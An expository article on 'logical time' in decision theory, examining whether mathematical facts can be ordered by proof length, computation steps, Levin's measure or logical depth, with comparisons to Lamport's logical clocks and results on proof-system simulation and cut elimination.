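# Ordering mathematical facts by computational cost or proof length as a basis for logical time

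## Logical time and what an ordering of facts is for

Logical time is an informal ordering of logical facts in which earlier facts may influence later ones, but not the reverse. A logical fact is a mathematical statement, or the output of a definite computation, whose truth never varies but may take work to find out. Examples are the equation 6288 + 1048 = 7336 and the move that a given chess program makes in a given position. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, particularly from work on agents that can predict one another's reasoning. One proposal for making logical time exact ranks facts by cost, which is the least amount of some stated resource, such as symbols of proof or steps of computing, needed to settle them. In this cost order, one fact comes before another if its cost is lower.

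Logical time orders mathematical facts so that people can reason about what would follow if things were otherwise. Such an ordering looks confused on the usual view of mathematics, in which statements do not become true at a moment. Users of logical time still accept that mathematical truths are timeless. They do not rely on intuitionism, which ties mathematical truth to having a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes time as essential to intuitionism, because a statement that nobody can prove today may become provable, and therefore valid, later.

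In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box holding $1,000. The contents of the closed box are already fixed when the agent chooses. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design and no signal passes between them, yet if both work they show the same answer to 6288 + 1048. The paper says that two systems that compute the same function both "subjunctively depend" on that function. An agent who follows the theory asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output, lets everything that depends on that output change, and holds the rest fixed.

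The function's output is itself a logical fact. If the function returns "take one box" on a given input, there is no possible world in which it returns anything else, so an agent considering a different output has to reason from a premise that contradicts logic. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their theory's main drawback is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they consider the problem technical and note that mathematicians reason well enough from suppositions like "the twin prime conjecture is false". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) is more doubtful. It asks which laws of logic fail under such a supposition and how the failure spreads, and it leaves open whether any satisfactory method exists. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) says the theory needs "something like a formal theory of logical causality". An ordering of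 logical facts would supply part of one, because supposing a fact false would then leave earlier facts unchanged and open only later ones to revision.

### Where the term comes from

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski 2018) introduces logical time with a chess example. A player considers moving her bishop, imagines the game that would follow, loses it within several moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game exists within logic even if nobody plays it on a board. The player is logically later than that game because her actual move depends on how it went. She also imagines the game before she moves, but the logical order comes only from the dependence, since the losing line was implicit in the rules and the position before she considered it.

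Demski says the term arose in a conference call with Daniel Demski, Alex Mennan and perhaps two others, but he does not remember who used it first. A commenter on the post, dranorter, supplies the original motivating example. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver will rescue him only if the driver trusts him to pay once they reach the city. Here the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces, who has just caught the hitchhiker in a lie, so repeating the promise will not help. The hitchhiker needs to show that some logical time has passed, meaning that he now stands later than a version of the encounter in which he took the ride and cheated, and later than the next version, in which Ekman had learned from this and left him to die.

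Demski called logical time an informal concept and an aid to intuition, and told readers "don't take it too seriously". He had no interest in anyone defining it formally, except for formal approaches to logical causality, because he thought a picture of logical time was just a picture of logical causality and the talk of time added nothing formal. This applies to every proposal below, so an exact ordering is useful only to the extent that it is right about which facts bear on which.

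Demski notes that the idea had already appeared in a post by Scott Garrabrant, who pictures a network with the agent as one of its nodes. If a path of arrows leads from a fact to the agent, the fact is in her past, and she can treat it as observed. If a path leads from her to the fact, it is in her future, and she partly controls it. If no path runs either way, the fact is space-like separated from her, a term borrowed from relativity, where it describes two events too far apart for any signal to link them. One could evaluate such a fact before or after the agent with the same result, since neither output changes the other. Much of the ordinary past is space-like separated from her rather than in her logical past, including any event of last century that has no effect on what she computes or observes. A fact that she has partly observed is harder to place, and Garrabrant tentatively suggests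 splitting it into an observed piece in her past and an unobserved piece that is space-like separated.

### Proof as a clock

Demski offers a toy model of this picture that one could calculate with. In it, a theorem prover proves every theorem in some order, for instance by length of proof, and "we can think of logical time as time-of-proof". He grants that logical truth is timeless, but replies to a commenter that any logical system must still have a proof ordering, based on what follows from what.

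The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal system as a set of axioms with rules of inference for generating new theorems. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier statements. Comparing proof lengths also requires deciding what counts as a proof and how to measure its length, and "proof system" here includes both decisions. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Cockburn (2013), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, lists Peano's axioms in plain words: zero is a number; every number has an immediate successor; zero is not the successor of any number; numbers with equal successors are equal; and a set that contains zero and the successor of every number in it contains every number. Logicians' version of PA applies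 the last axiom only to properties that a formula of arithmetic can express, and adds axioms for addition and multiplication.

The rules for addition are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) is the successor of y. A prover that works only by these rules gets 2 + 1 = 3 after using the second rule once. For 6288 + 1048 it has to use that rule 1,048 times, so it proves the small sum long before the large one. The derivation of the large sum passes through every sum from 6288 + 1 to 6288 + 1047, all of which take fewer steps to derive this way, and to that extent the order of proof reflects what the result depends on. But the order also places 2 + 1 = 3 in the large sum's past, even though the derivation of the large sum never uses it.

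### Two kinds of dependence

Fact B depends on fact A when B is as it is because of A. The dependence is structural if A is an input in computing B, and counterfactual if B would have been different had A been different.

One fact can depend structurally on another without depending on it counterfactually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a causal example in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. Her action caused the death through a chain from trigger to bullet to victim, but if she had done nothing, her partner would have killed the dictator anyway. Arithmetic has similar cases. Suppose a program tests whether 30 is composite by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stops at the first divisor. Its answer depends structurally on the fact that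 2 divides 30, but not counterfactually, because if that test had failed, the program would have gone on to 3 and returned the same answer. The two calculators show counterfactual dependence without structural dependence. Neither takes the other's output as an input, but someone who supposes that one of them, while working properly, shows a different sum will suppose the same of the other.

For mathematics, counterfactual dependence is hard even to define. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C. It is also true, vacuously, when no possible world contains A. No possible world contains a 30 that 2 fails to divide, so every conditional that starts from this supposition comes out true. By the same reasoning every mathematical fact would depend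 counterfactually on every other, in both directions, and a relation that holds between all pairs orders nothing. (Lewis framed his definition for distinct events, not theorems.)

Causal models suggest a way around this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model entails counterfactual claims about a system and predicts the effects of interventions on it. To intervene, one sets a variable by hand and recomputes whatever takes it as an input. This is easy in the divisor program, where one can overwrite the result of the first test with "no" and let the rest run. But someone must first specify which results feed into which, and nobody has done this for mathematical facts in general. Much of the appeal of ordering facts by computational cost or proof length is that it appears to give a before and after without such a specification.

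### Lamport's clocks and four requirements

Computer scientists met a related problem in machines that share no clock. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considers processes that each run through a sequence of events and exchange messages. He defines "happened before" as the smallest relation that meets three conditions: an event happened before any later event in the same process; the sending of a message happened before its receipt; and if *a* happened before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*. Two events are concurrent when neither happened before the other. "*a* happened before *b*" means that *a* could have causally affected *b*, so concurrent events are the counterpart of Garrabrant's space-like separated facts.

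A logical clock, in Lamport's sense, gives each event a number and needs no timing mechanism. Each process raises a counter between events, stamps its messages with the current value, and on receiving a message moves its own counter past the stamp. These rules secure what Lamport calls the Clock Condition, with C(*a*) for the number given to *a*:

if *a* happened before *b*, then C(*a*) < C(*b*).

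Lamport shows that the converse cannot hold. If a smaller number always indicated possible influence, concurrent events would have to share a number. Let *p* and *p′* be successive events in one process, and let *q*, in another process, be concurrent with both. Then *p* and *p′* would both have the same number as *q*, which violates the Clock Condition because *p* and *p′* must have different numbers.

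So a smaller timestamp does not show influence. Mattern points out in *Logical Time* that if counters go up by one, an event's number is one more than the length of the longest chain of influence leading to it, so unrelated events with chains of different lengths look as if one came first. Vector clocks fix this by replacing the single number with a list that has one entry per process, recording how many of that process's events could have influenced the present one. One list is smaller than another exactly when a chain of influence leads from the first event to the second. The lists get long in large systems, and in general they cannot be shortened without losing this exact match. Castello, Redmond and Kuper (2024), in *Inductive Diagrams for Causal Reasoning*, have verified the Clock Condition by machine for both kinds of clock.

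Lamport starts from a record of who sent what to whom and constructs numbers that respect it. The cost proposal starts from the numbers, and whether they respect any dependence is then a question to investigate. His clocks still suggest what to ask of an ordering of logical facts:

1. Facts that others depend on come first.
2. There are no cycles, so that no fact comes before itself by way of others.
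3. Unrelated facts are not forced into an order.
4. The order survives harmless changes of notation or machine.

The first requirement is the Clock Condition, applied to facts instead of events. An ordering might satisfy it for structural dependence but not for counterfactual dependence, or vice versa, so each test must specify which kind of dependence it covers.

A cost order satisfies the second automatically, because numbers cannot increase in a circle. It is less clear whether this is a merit. In *Saving Time*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garrabrant describes two programs that cooperate with each other, each because of a proof about the other. He wants to say that each one's cooperation causes the other's, and he considers the loop an important part of the structure. He hopes to unravel it through abstraction, with an abstract proof of cooperation coming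 before either program's actual run. A cost order would remove the loop much more simply, by putting the lower-cost fact first.

Lamport's argument about *p*, *p′* and *q* also shows that an ordering cannot meet the third requirement in general if it compares single numbers and treats facts as unrelated only when their numbers are equal. How much this matters depends on how the ordering is used. An agent might use it to consider what would follow if her output were different, holding all earlier facts fixed. Placing an unrelated fact earlier does no harm, since it should stay fixed anyway, but placing it later is more dangerous because she may think she influences it.

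On the fourth point, writing numerals in binary or buying a faster processor should not change which facts can influence which. Lamport extends his partial order to a total one by breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. He notes that the events determine only the partial order, so different clocks yield different total orders. The total order is still useful because processes competing for a shared resource can all follow it as a convention. A cost order that changed with the notation could also serve as a convention, but an agent could not use it to work out which facts her choice affects.

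## Ways to measure the cost of a fact

To order facts by cost, we have to choose a resource to measure and define when a fact counts as settled. A proof system settles a statement by proving it or its negation, so the cost of a false statement is the cost of refuting it. The system must be consistent, because an inconsistent one proves every statement and its negation. For the resource, logicians count the symbols or lines in a proof, programmers count computation steps, and some measures combine running time with program length. These measures often put the same two facts in different orders. The running time of the fastest program, one of the most natural measures, gives no order among single yes-or-no facts.

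### Symbols and lines

Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, treat a proof as a string over a finite alphabet and take its length to be the number of symbols in it. The cost of a theorem is then the length of the shortest string that proves it. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, writes this minimum as ‖φ‖ for a statement φ and sets it to infinity if φ has no proof. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, a post about reasoning from false mathematical premises, uses the same quantity as a "distance" from a set of axioms to a statement. To cover false statements as well, write ¬φ for the negation of φ and let

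cost(φ) = the smaller of ‖φ‖ and ‖¬φ‖.

A statement and its negation then have similar costs. If φ has a proof, a few more lines turn it into a proof of ¬¬φ, which refutes ¬φ. Those lines add at most a constant multiple of the length of φ to the proof's length.

A coarser measure than the number of symbols in a proof is the number of lines, where each line is one formula. Krajíček defines both in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, along with a third measure, the depth of the most deeply nested formula. A proof never has more lines than symbols, but a line can be any length. In the system that Pudlák uses, every statement of the form "A implies A" is an axiom, so it has a one-line proof even if A has a million symbols. In *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, Krajíček and Pudlák (1988) find that bounding the number of symbols in terms of the number of lines is much harder than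 the reverse, particularly in a language with function symbols such as + and S.

### A toy arithmetic

The two rules for addition, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), define an arithmetic simple enough to work out the cost of any sum by hand. The number n is written as 0 with n S's in front, so 3 is S(S(S(0))). To compute m + n, one applies the second rule n times, each time moving one S from the second number to the outside of the sum. The first rule then removes the remaining "+ 0". At each stage only one rule applies, and only in one place, so the computation always takes exactly n + 1 steps.

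For 100 + 1 the whole computation is

100 + S(0) → S(100 + 0) → S(100),

which is two steps. For 1 + 100 it takes 101 steps to reach the same number. The cost order therefore puts 100 + 1 = 101 well before 1 + 100 = 101, although the two sums differ only in which number stands first. (Rules that took apart the first number instead of the second would reverse them.)

Counting symbols gives a different order even here. Leave out the brackets and write the successive expressions one after another. Each of the first n + 1 expressions contains m + n S's, two zeros and a plus sign, and the result contains m + n S's and one zero. The total is

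(n + 1)(m + n + 3) + (m + n + 1).

The sum 100 + 1 takes 310 symbols and 2 steps, while 3 + 4 takes 58 symbols and 5 steps. So 100 + 1 = 101 comes before 3 + 4 = 7 if we count steps, but after it if we count symbols.

Refuting a false equation such as 1 + 2 = 4 requires the two rules and two more of Peano's axioms. Three rewriting steps turn the equation into 3 = 4. Three uses of the axiom that numbers with equal successors are equal then reduce this to 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom that zero is not a successor. The refutation takes seven steps, compared with three to prove 1 + 2 = 3.

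### Position in a prover's list

Making Demski's toy model of logical time exact requires specifying how its theorem prover works. Suppose the prover goes through all strings of symbols, from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length. Whenever a string is a proof, the prover adds the proof's last line to a list, unless that line is already there. A theorem's cost is its position on the list, and a false statement has the same cost as its negation.

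This list is consistent with the symbol count for theorems, since a theorem with a shorter proof always appears earlier. When two theorems have equally long shortest proofs, the list orders them by the alphabetical order of those proofs, which is arbitrary. The list is an impractical way to find theorems. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives 20⁵⁰ strings of length 50, so the prover may have to check about 10⁶⁵ strings before it reaches a theorem whose shortest proof has 50 symbols.

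A fact's position on a list depends on the prover that produces the list, unlike its symbol count, which is a minimum over all possible proofs. For example, another prover could start from the axioms and, in each round, add everything that follows from the current list by a single use of a rule, introducing new axioms gradually if there are infinitely many. A long instance of a simple axiom might then come early.

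### Running time and the program that prints the answer

Many of the facts that matter in decision theory are about programs, such as the move that a chess program makes in a given position. An obvious cost for such a fact is the number of steps the program takes to produce its output. This number is exact whenever the program halts, but it can be misleading. Adding an idle loop to the chess program makes the move a later fact without changing anything else about it. The measure is also undefined for facts that are not about the output of a particular program. Running a program can never establish that it will not halt, even when PA has a short proof of this, as it does for a two-line program that repeats the same instruction.

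Using the running time of the fastest program that gives the right answer would exclude idle loops, but it would assign the same time to every yes-or-no fact. Take Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One program prints "yes" and halts, and another prints "no" and halts. One of them is right, so the fastest correct program takes only as long as it takes to print a word. This holds even though nobody knows which program is right, because the minimum is taken over all programs that exist. The same argument applies to "2 is even" and every other yes-or-no fact.

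Complexity theory avoids this difficulty by requiring one program to answer an infinite family of questions, such as whether *n* is composite, for each *n*. No finite table of stored answers can cover the whole family. But this gives only the rate at which running time grows across the family, and ordering facts requires a cost for each one.

One repair is to fix a program in advance and measure each fact by the time this program takes on it. This rules out a program that only prints "yes", because the same program has to handle other questions too. But a fixed program can still contain stored answers. Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, gives an example with formulas that express the pigeonhole principle, which says that *n* + 1 pigeons do not fit into *n* holes with one pigeon to a hole. These formulas are hard to prove in resolution,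 a simple proof system, but have easily computed proofs in a stronger one. Program A searches for resolution proofs. Program B writes out the known proof in the stronger system if its input is one of the pigeonhole formulas, and otherwise runs A. B is the better program by the usual comparison of running times, but Krajíček finds this intuitively wrong, because B only adds a stored way to prove one type of simple formula. The pigeonhole formulas come early in the ordering if B is the fixed program and late if A is.

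Another repair is to require the program to output a proof instead of just "yes" or "no", so that printing "yes" no longer settles Goldbach's conjecture. But if any program is allowed, the fastest one stores the shortest proof and copies it out, which takes about one step per symbol. No program can write a proof in fewer steps than the proof has symbols, so the fastest program's running time is again the number of symbols in the shortest proof, apart from small differences between machines.

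### Levin's measure

Leonid Levin's measure counts the length of the program as well as its running time, so that a stored answer is no longer free. Let |*e*| be the length of a program *e* in bits. In the form that Krajíček uses, the cost of producing a string *w* from an input *u* is

Kt(*w* | *u*) = the least value of |*e*| + log *t*,

where *e* ranges over programs that turn *u* into *w* within *t* steps, and log *t* is the logarithm to base 2, rounded up. Making the program one bit longer costs as much as doubling the running time. A 20-bit program that needs 2²⁵ steps scores 45, so it beats a 40-bit program that needs only 2¹⁰ steps and scores 50.

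This measure alone does not solve the problem of the printed answer, because the programs that print "yes" and "no" are both short and fast. Krajíček applies it to proofs instead. He defines the cost of a statement τ in a proof system P, written *i*_P(τ), as the least Kt(*w* | τ) among all P-proofs *w* of τ. His statements are propositional tautologies, which are formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" that are true under every assignment of true and false to their variables. The definition applies equally well to proofs in PA.

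The program receives the statement as input without adding to the cost, so long trivial statements have a low cost. For example, let ρ be a long random formula. In a suitable proof system, "ρ or not ρ" is its own proof, so the program only has to copy its input. The cost is the logarithm of the statement's length plus a constant, or about 20 plus the constant for a million symbols. Measured in symbols, the cost would be at least a million.

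Levin's measure also assigns high values to some facts with short proofs. Krajíček considers a function *h* that scrambles strings of *n* bits, never sends two strings to the same result, and is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. For a scrambled string *b*, the statement to prove is that any *x* with *h*(*x*) = *b* has a certain feature that nobody can feasibly work out from *b* alone. A short proof names the original string *a*, checks that *h*(*a*) = *b*, uses the fact that no other string gives *b*, and reads the feature off *a*. To find a proof without being told *a*, a program would in effect have to compute the feature from *b*. For almost every *b*, the value *i*_P therefore grows faster than any multiple of log *n*, although the number of symbols in the proof grows only polynomially. The example assumes that functions such as *h* exist, which most complexity theorists believe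 but nobody has proved. Krajíček points out that any such gap between proof size and the difficulty of search would imply P ≠ NP.

The measure adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time because of its connection with search. Someone who does not know which program will find the proof can try them all. Krajíček's procedure takes *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, runs every program *e* for every time *t* with |*e*| + log *t* = *i*, and checks whether the output is a proof of τ. It succeeds when *i* reaches *i*_P(τ), after a total time of at most 2^(*c* · *i*_P(τ)) for some constant *c*. Conversely, a search program A needs at least roughly 2^(*i*_P(τ) − |A|) steps. Up to the constant multiple *c*, Levin's measure is the logarithm of the time it takes to find a proof from scratch.

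Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the general bound that Levin and Ray Solomonoff established for problems whose solutions are checkable. If a specialised solver A has a description of ℓ(A) bits and solves a problem *x* in time T_A(*x*), then a universal solver takes at most

2^ℓ(A) · T_A(*x*).

The factor does not depend on *x*, but for a solver with a 100-bit description it is about 10³⁰. Achille and Soatto observe that earlier experience can reduce the factor, because a solver that reuses parts of earlier solutions has a shorter description. Similarly, a reasoner who has already settled related facts may find the next proof far sooner than one who starts with nothing, but the cost order does not reflect this unless the input includes the earlier results.

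Symbol count measures how much one has to write down or check once a proof has been found, while Levin's measure reflects how hard the proof is to find. If logical time is meant to identify which facts a reasoner could already have taken into account, Levin's measure seems more suitable.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth also depends on both program length and running time, but uses length only to decide which programs count. Bennett motivates the measure in *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) by reasoning that if the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, then that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. In a common version of the definition, the depth of a string *x* at significance level *s* is the least running time among the programs that output *x* and are at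 most *s* bits longer than the shortest one. Without the allowance of *s* bits, the measure would be unstable, because a program one bit longer than the shortest would not count even if it ran a million times faster.

A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to print it. A string of a million zeros is shallow, since a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains more or less the whole string and only needs to copy it out, though the string has a high value on Levin's measure.

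Depth is defined for strings, so we need a string to represent the fact. The word "yes" is a poor choice because it is shallow whatever the question was. The fact's shortest proof is a better choice, but its depth depends heavily on *s*. If *s* is larger than the number of bits in the proof, a program can store the proof, and the depth is only the time needed to copy it. If *s* is small, the programs that qualify may have to search for the proof. A program that contains only the statement and an instruction to try all strings in order is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the proof, because any program that outputs the proof also outputs the statement as its last line. So for a small *s* the depth could be as large as the time of an exhaustive search.

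*Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, discusses the limits of depth as a measure of physical time. No program can compute depth in general, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every string. Changing the machine multiplies the running times by a factor and shifts the significance level. The preprint's main objection is that depth is a minimum over all programs that could produce an object, so it describes the fastest route to the object rather than the route actually taken. The shortest proof has the same limitation, since a computation that uses a fact may have reached it by a longer route.

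Bennett proved that no deterministic process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones. This result, called the slow growth law, suits an ordering well. Costs measured in symbols have a similar property, which is easier to derive.

### What follows from the definitions

The cost of a fact in symbols is either a positive whole number or infinity, so for any two facts, either one comes first or they tie. No sequence of facts can keep getting earlier forever, because positive whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever. Every collection of facts therefore has an earliest member, or several tied for first. The same is true when cost is measured in lines or running time.

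If we count symbols, each settled fact also has only finitely many facts before it. An alphabet of *k* symbols allows *kⁿ* strings of length *n*, so only finitely many proofs are shorter than a given one. So if a system has infinitely many theorems, then for any number N, all but finitely many of them need proofs longer than N symbols. If we count lines or steps instead, infinitely many facts can come before a given one. In the toy arithmetic, *m* + 0 = *m* takes one step for every *m*, so infinitely many facts come before 1 + 1 = 2.

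A proof ends with the statement it proves, so it has at least as many symbols as its theorem. Ordering facts by proof length therefore puts long but trivial statements late. Calude and Staiger give the example of statements that a large power of 2 is even, with the exponent written in binary. To prove one, it is enough to note that the number is a positive power of 2 and hence even, and they put the proof's length at no more than *n* + log *n* symbols for a long enough statement of *n* symbols. But if the exponent has a million digits, the statement still comes after every theorem that has a proof of under a million symbols, including some whose proofs took mathematicians a long time to find.

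Short statements can also come late in an ordering by proof length. Calude and Staiger show that in PA, or in the standard axioms of set theory, no computable function *f* bounds the length of a theorem's shortest proof in terms of the theorem's length. Suppose that every theorem of *n* symbols had a proof of fewer than *f*(*n*) symbols. One could then decide whether a statement of *n* symbols is a theorem by computing *f*(*n*) and checking whether any string of fewer than *f*(*n*) symbols proves it. This procedure would always halt with the right answer, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no such procedure exists.

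They also adapt a result by Juris Hartmanis on trivial truths with long proofs. For any computable function *f*, one can construct an infinite set of theorems and a program that recognises them, such that whenever the program uses *s* cells of memory on a theorem, the theorem's shortest proof has at least *f*(*s*) symbols. A special-purpose program can therefore recognise a theorem using little memory even though the theorem comes very late in an ordering by proof length.

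The counterpart of Bennett's slow growth law concerns a statement B that follows from another statement A. Write → for "implies" and |B| for the number of symbols in B. Pudlak notes that in any system with modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and A → B to B,

‖B‖ ≤ ‖A‖ + ‖A → B‖ + |B| + *c*,

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the system. To see this, write out the shortest proof of A, then the shortest proof of A → B, and finish with B. Counting lines, one needs only a single extra line. Read the other way round, the inequality implies that if B costs far more than A, and is not itself a very long statement, then A → B must be expensive too. So a cheap fact cannot lead to an expensive one by a cheap inference. Levin's measure obeys a similar inequality, with a logarithmic term added because a program made of two parts has to mark where the first part ends.

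The inequality does not require B to come after A, and a short proof of A → B does not indicate that B depends on A. In Pudlak's system, B → (A → B) is an axiom, so if B has a short proof, A → B also has one for any reasonably short A, even if A is unrelated to B.

If a system neither proves nor refutes a statement, the statement's cost is infinite, so all such statements tie for last place in the order. Infinite cost is different from a finite cost that is too large to reach in practice. Calude and Staiger discuss a sentence which states that it has no proof in PA with fewer than N symbols. If PA is consistent, the sentence has no proof that short, so it is true. PA can prove it by checking the finitely many strings with fewer than N symbols, so its cost is finite but at least N. If N is greater than 10⁸⁰, a rough estimate of the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe, nobody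 could write the proof down even with one symbol on each particle.

For a statement known to be settled one way or the other, a program can compute the cost in symbols by going through all strings, shortest first, until it finds a proof of the statement or of its negation. Levin's measure is computable for settled statements in the same way, since there are only finitely many programs and time limits to try at each level. Cost in lines is harder to compute. Pudlak reports a theorem by Samuel Buss that, for one standard type of proof system, no program can decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most *n* lines. A search over such proofs may never end, because the lines can be of any length. If a statement has an *n*-line proof, a program can compute a limit on the number of symbols in its shortest proof, but that proof may have more than *n* lines. So someone with a ten-line proof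 of a theorem may have no general method for finding out whether the theorem also has a nine-line proof.

No program can tell for every statement whether its cost in symbols is finite. Suppose one could, and consider Calude and Staiger's sentences of the form "program P never halts on input *v*". If P halts, a record of its run refutes the sentence, so the cost is finite. An infinite cost would therefore show that P never halts. If the cost were finite, a search would eventually find a proof or refutation of the sentence, which would show whether P halts, provided that the system proves no false sentence of this kind. The program and the search would together solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. This limit does not apply to some weaker theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. An algorithm decides every statement in it,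 so every cost is finite and computable.

To place an open question in the order, one can search all PA proofs of up to *n* symbols. If the search fails, the cost is greater than *n*. Getting the exact cost this way requires finding a proof, which settles the question.

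## How the order changes with the proof system and the machine

The toy arithmetic puts 100 + 1 = 101 well before 1 + 100 = 101, but the two facts change places if its rules take apart the first number in a sum instead of the second:

0 + y = y and S(x) + y = S(x + y).

If the rules for addition recurse on the first argument instead of the second, computing *m* + *n* takes *m* + 1 steps rather than *n* + 1, even though both sets of rules prove exactly the same equations between numerals. The ordering by step count therefore changes with the rules, whereas an ordering of logical facts was supposed to stay the same under harmless changes of notation or machine.

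Changing the axioms can move any theorem to the front of the order. If we add a theorem φ of PA to the axioms, the new system proves the same statements as the old one, but φ now has a one-line proof. If we count lines, φ ties with the other axioms and comes before every theorem that is not an axiom. If we count symbols, its shortest proof is now only as long as φ itself, which is the minimum possible. Wolfram Science's *Implications for Mathematics and Its Foundations* notes that in ordinary logic, too, a different axiom system usually changes the length of a particular proof.

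However, adding one theorem φ as an axiom shortens any other theorem's shortest proof by at most *k* symbols, where *k* is the length of the shortest proof of φ in the old system. This is because any new proof that uses φ as an axiom becomes an old proof when we replace the line φ with those *k* symbols. Two theorems whose shortest old proofs differ in length by more than *k* symbols therefore stay in the same order. But *k* may be enormous, and the argument fails if someone adds infinitely many theorems at once.

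### Machines

Running times depend on the machine in a similar way. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. To check whether a string of 1,000 letters is a palindrome, a machine with two tapes can copy the string to the second tape, rewind one tape, and compare the two copies in opposite directions, which takes about 3,000 steps. A machine with one tape has to carry letters from one end of the string to the other, and the obvious method takes about 250,000 steps. Searching a string of 10,000 letters for a letter that does not occur in it takes about 10,000 steps on either machine. The palindrome fact therefore comes before the search result on the two-tape machine but after it on the one-tape machine.

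The distortion is limited here too. A one-tape machine can simulate a two-tape machine by storing the contents of both tapes side by side and marking the position of each head. A computation of *t* steps reaches at most about *t* cells on each tape, so simulating one step takes at most a few sweeps over those cells, and simulating the whole computation takes at most a constant multiple of *t*² steps. The usual models of a classical computer can all simulate one another with at most polynomial overhead, meaning that the overhead is bounded by some fixed power of the running time.

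Quantum computers are probably an exception. Shor's algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and nobody knows a classical algorithm that does. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* uses this example to argue that a step count is always relative to a model of computation.

### Translating between propositional systems

In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979), Cook and Reckhow worked out how to compare proof systems for propositional logic. They defined a proof system very broadly as any polynomial-time computable function whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. If the function maps a string *x* to a tautology φ, then *x* is a proof of φ. Textbook systems fit the definition because a program can check each line of a proof and output the last one. System *A* p-simulates system *B* if a polynomial-time program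 translates every proof in *B* into a proof of the same formula in *A*.

By this standard, most textbook systems are close together. A Frege system can derive whatever follows from given premises using a finite set of axiom schemes and rules, such as modus ponens. Cook and Reckhow show that translating a proof between two Frege systems with the same connectives multiplies the number of lines by at most a constant *c*. They replace each use of a rule with a derivation, in the other system, of the rule's conclusion from its premises. Since there are finitely many rules, one of these derivations is the longest, and *c* is its number of lines.

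Natural deduction, which lets one assume a formula temporarily and discharge it later, is also equivalent to a Frege system up to a polynomial change in proof length. Translating a proof by removing the assumptions one at a time could double its length at each step, giving a factor of 2^*m* for *m* nested assumptions. Cook and Reckhow avoid this by removing all the assumptions at once.

Their definition also admits artificial systems that add an infinite family of axioms. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) describes one, following an argument by Krajíček and Pudlák. Let U be a consistent theory, and for each *n* let σ_*n* be a propositional formula expressing that no string of at most *n* symbols is a U-proof of a contradiction. Suppose we change a proof system only by making it accept a row of *n* ones as a proof of σ_*n*. (Under Cook and Reckhow's definition,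 a proof need not contain the formula it proves.) Each σ_*n* is a tautology, so the altered system still proves only tautologies. But σ_*n* now has a proof of *n* symbols, however long its shortest proof was before.

### Proofs without lemmas

The differences become far larger when only one of the systems allows lemmas. In Gerhard Gentzen's sequent calculus, the rule for using a lemma is called cut. It lets one conclude B from a proof of A and a proof of B from A. Gentzen showed that every theorem of pure logic also has a proof without cuts. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, credits Statman and Orevkov with discovering that even the shortest cut-free proof can be vastly longer than a proof with cuts.

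The example that Buss works through resembles the toy arithmetic. Let I be a property of numbers about which we assume only two things: I holds of 0, and if I holds of *x*, then it holds of *x* + 1. The aim is to prove that I holds of some large number N. Without lemmas, the proof has to apply the second assumption separately to every number from 0 to N − 1. If it left out some number *n*, then everything it used would also be true of the property "is at most *n*", which N does not have. (The argument still works if we allow lemmas that do not contain "for all" or "there is".)

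Lemmas allow a much shorter proof. Let J(*x*) mean that for every *y*, if I holds of *y*, then I holds of *y* + 2^*x*. J holds of 0, because 2⁰ = 1. If J holds of *x*, it also holds of *x* + 1, because adding 2^*x* twice is the same as adding 2^(*x*+1). So J has the same two features that we assumed for I. Setting *y* = 0 also shows that if J holds of *x*, then I holds of 2^*x*. We can then define a third property from J as we defined J from I, and so on. Each new level makes the longest branch of the proof only a little longer, but raises the number we can reach from *n* to 2^*n*. One to six levels reach 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536.

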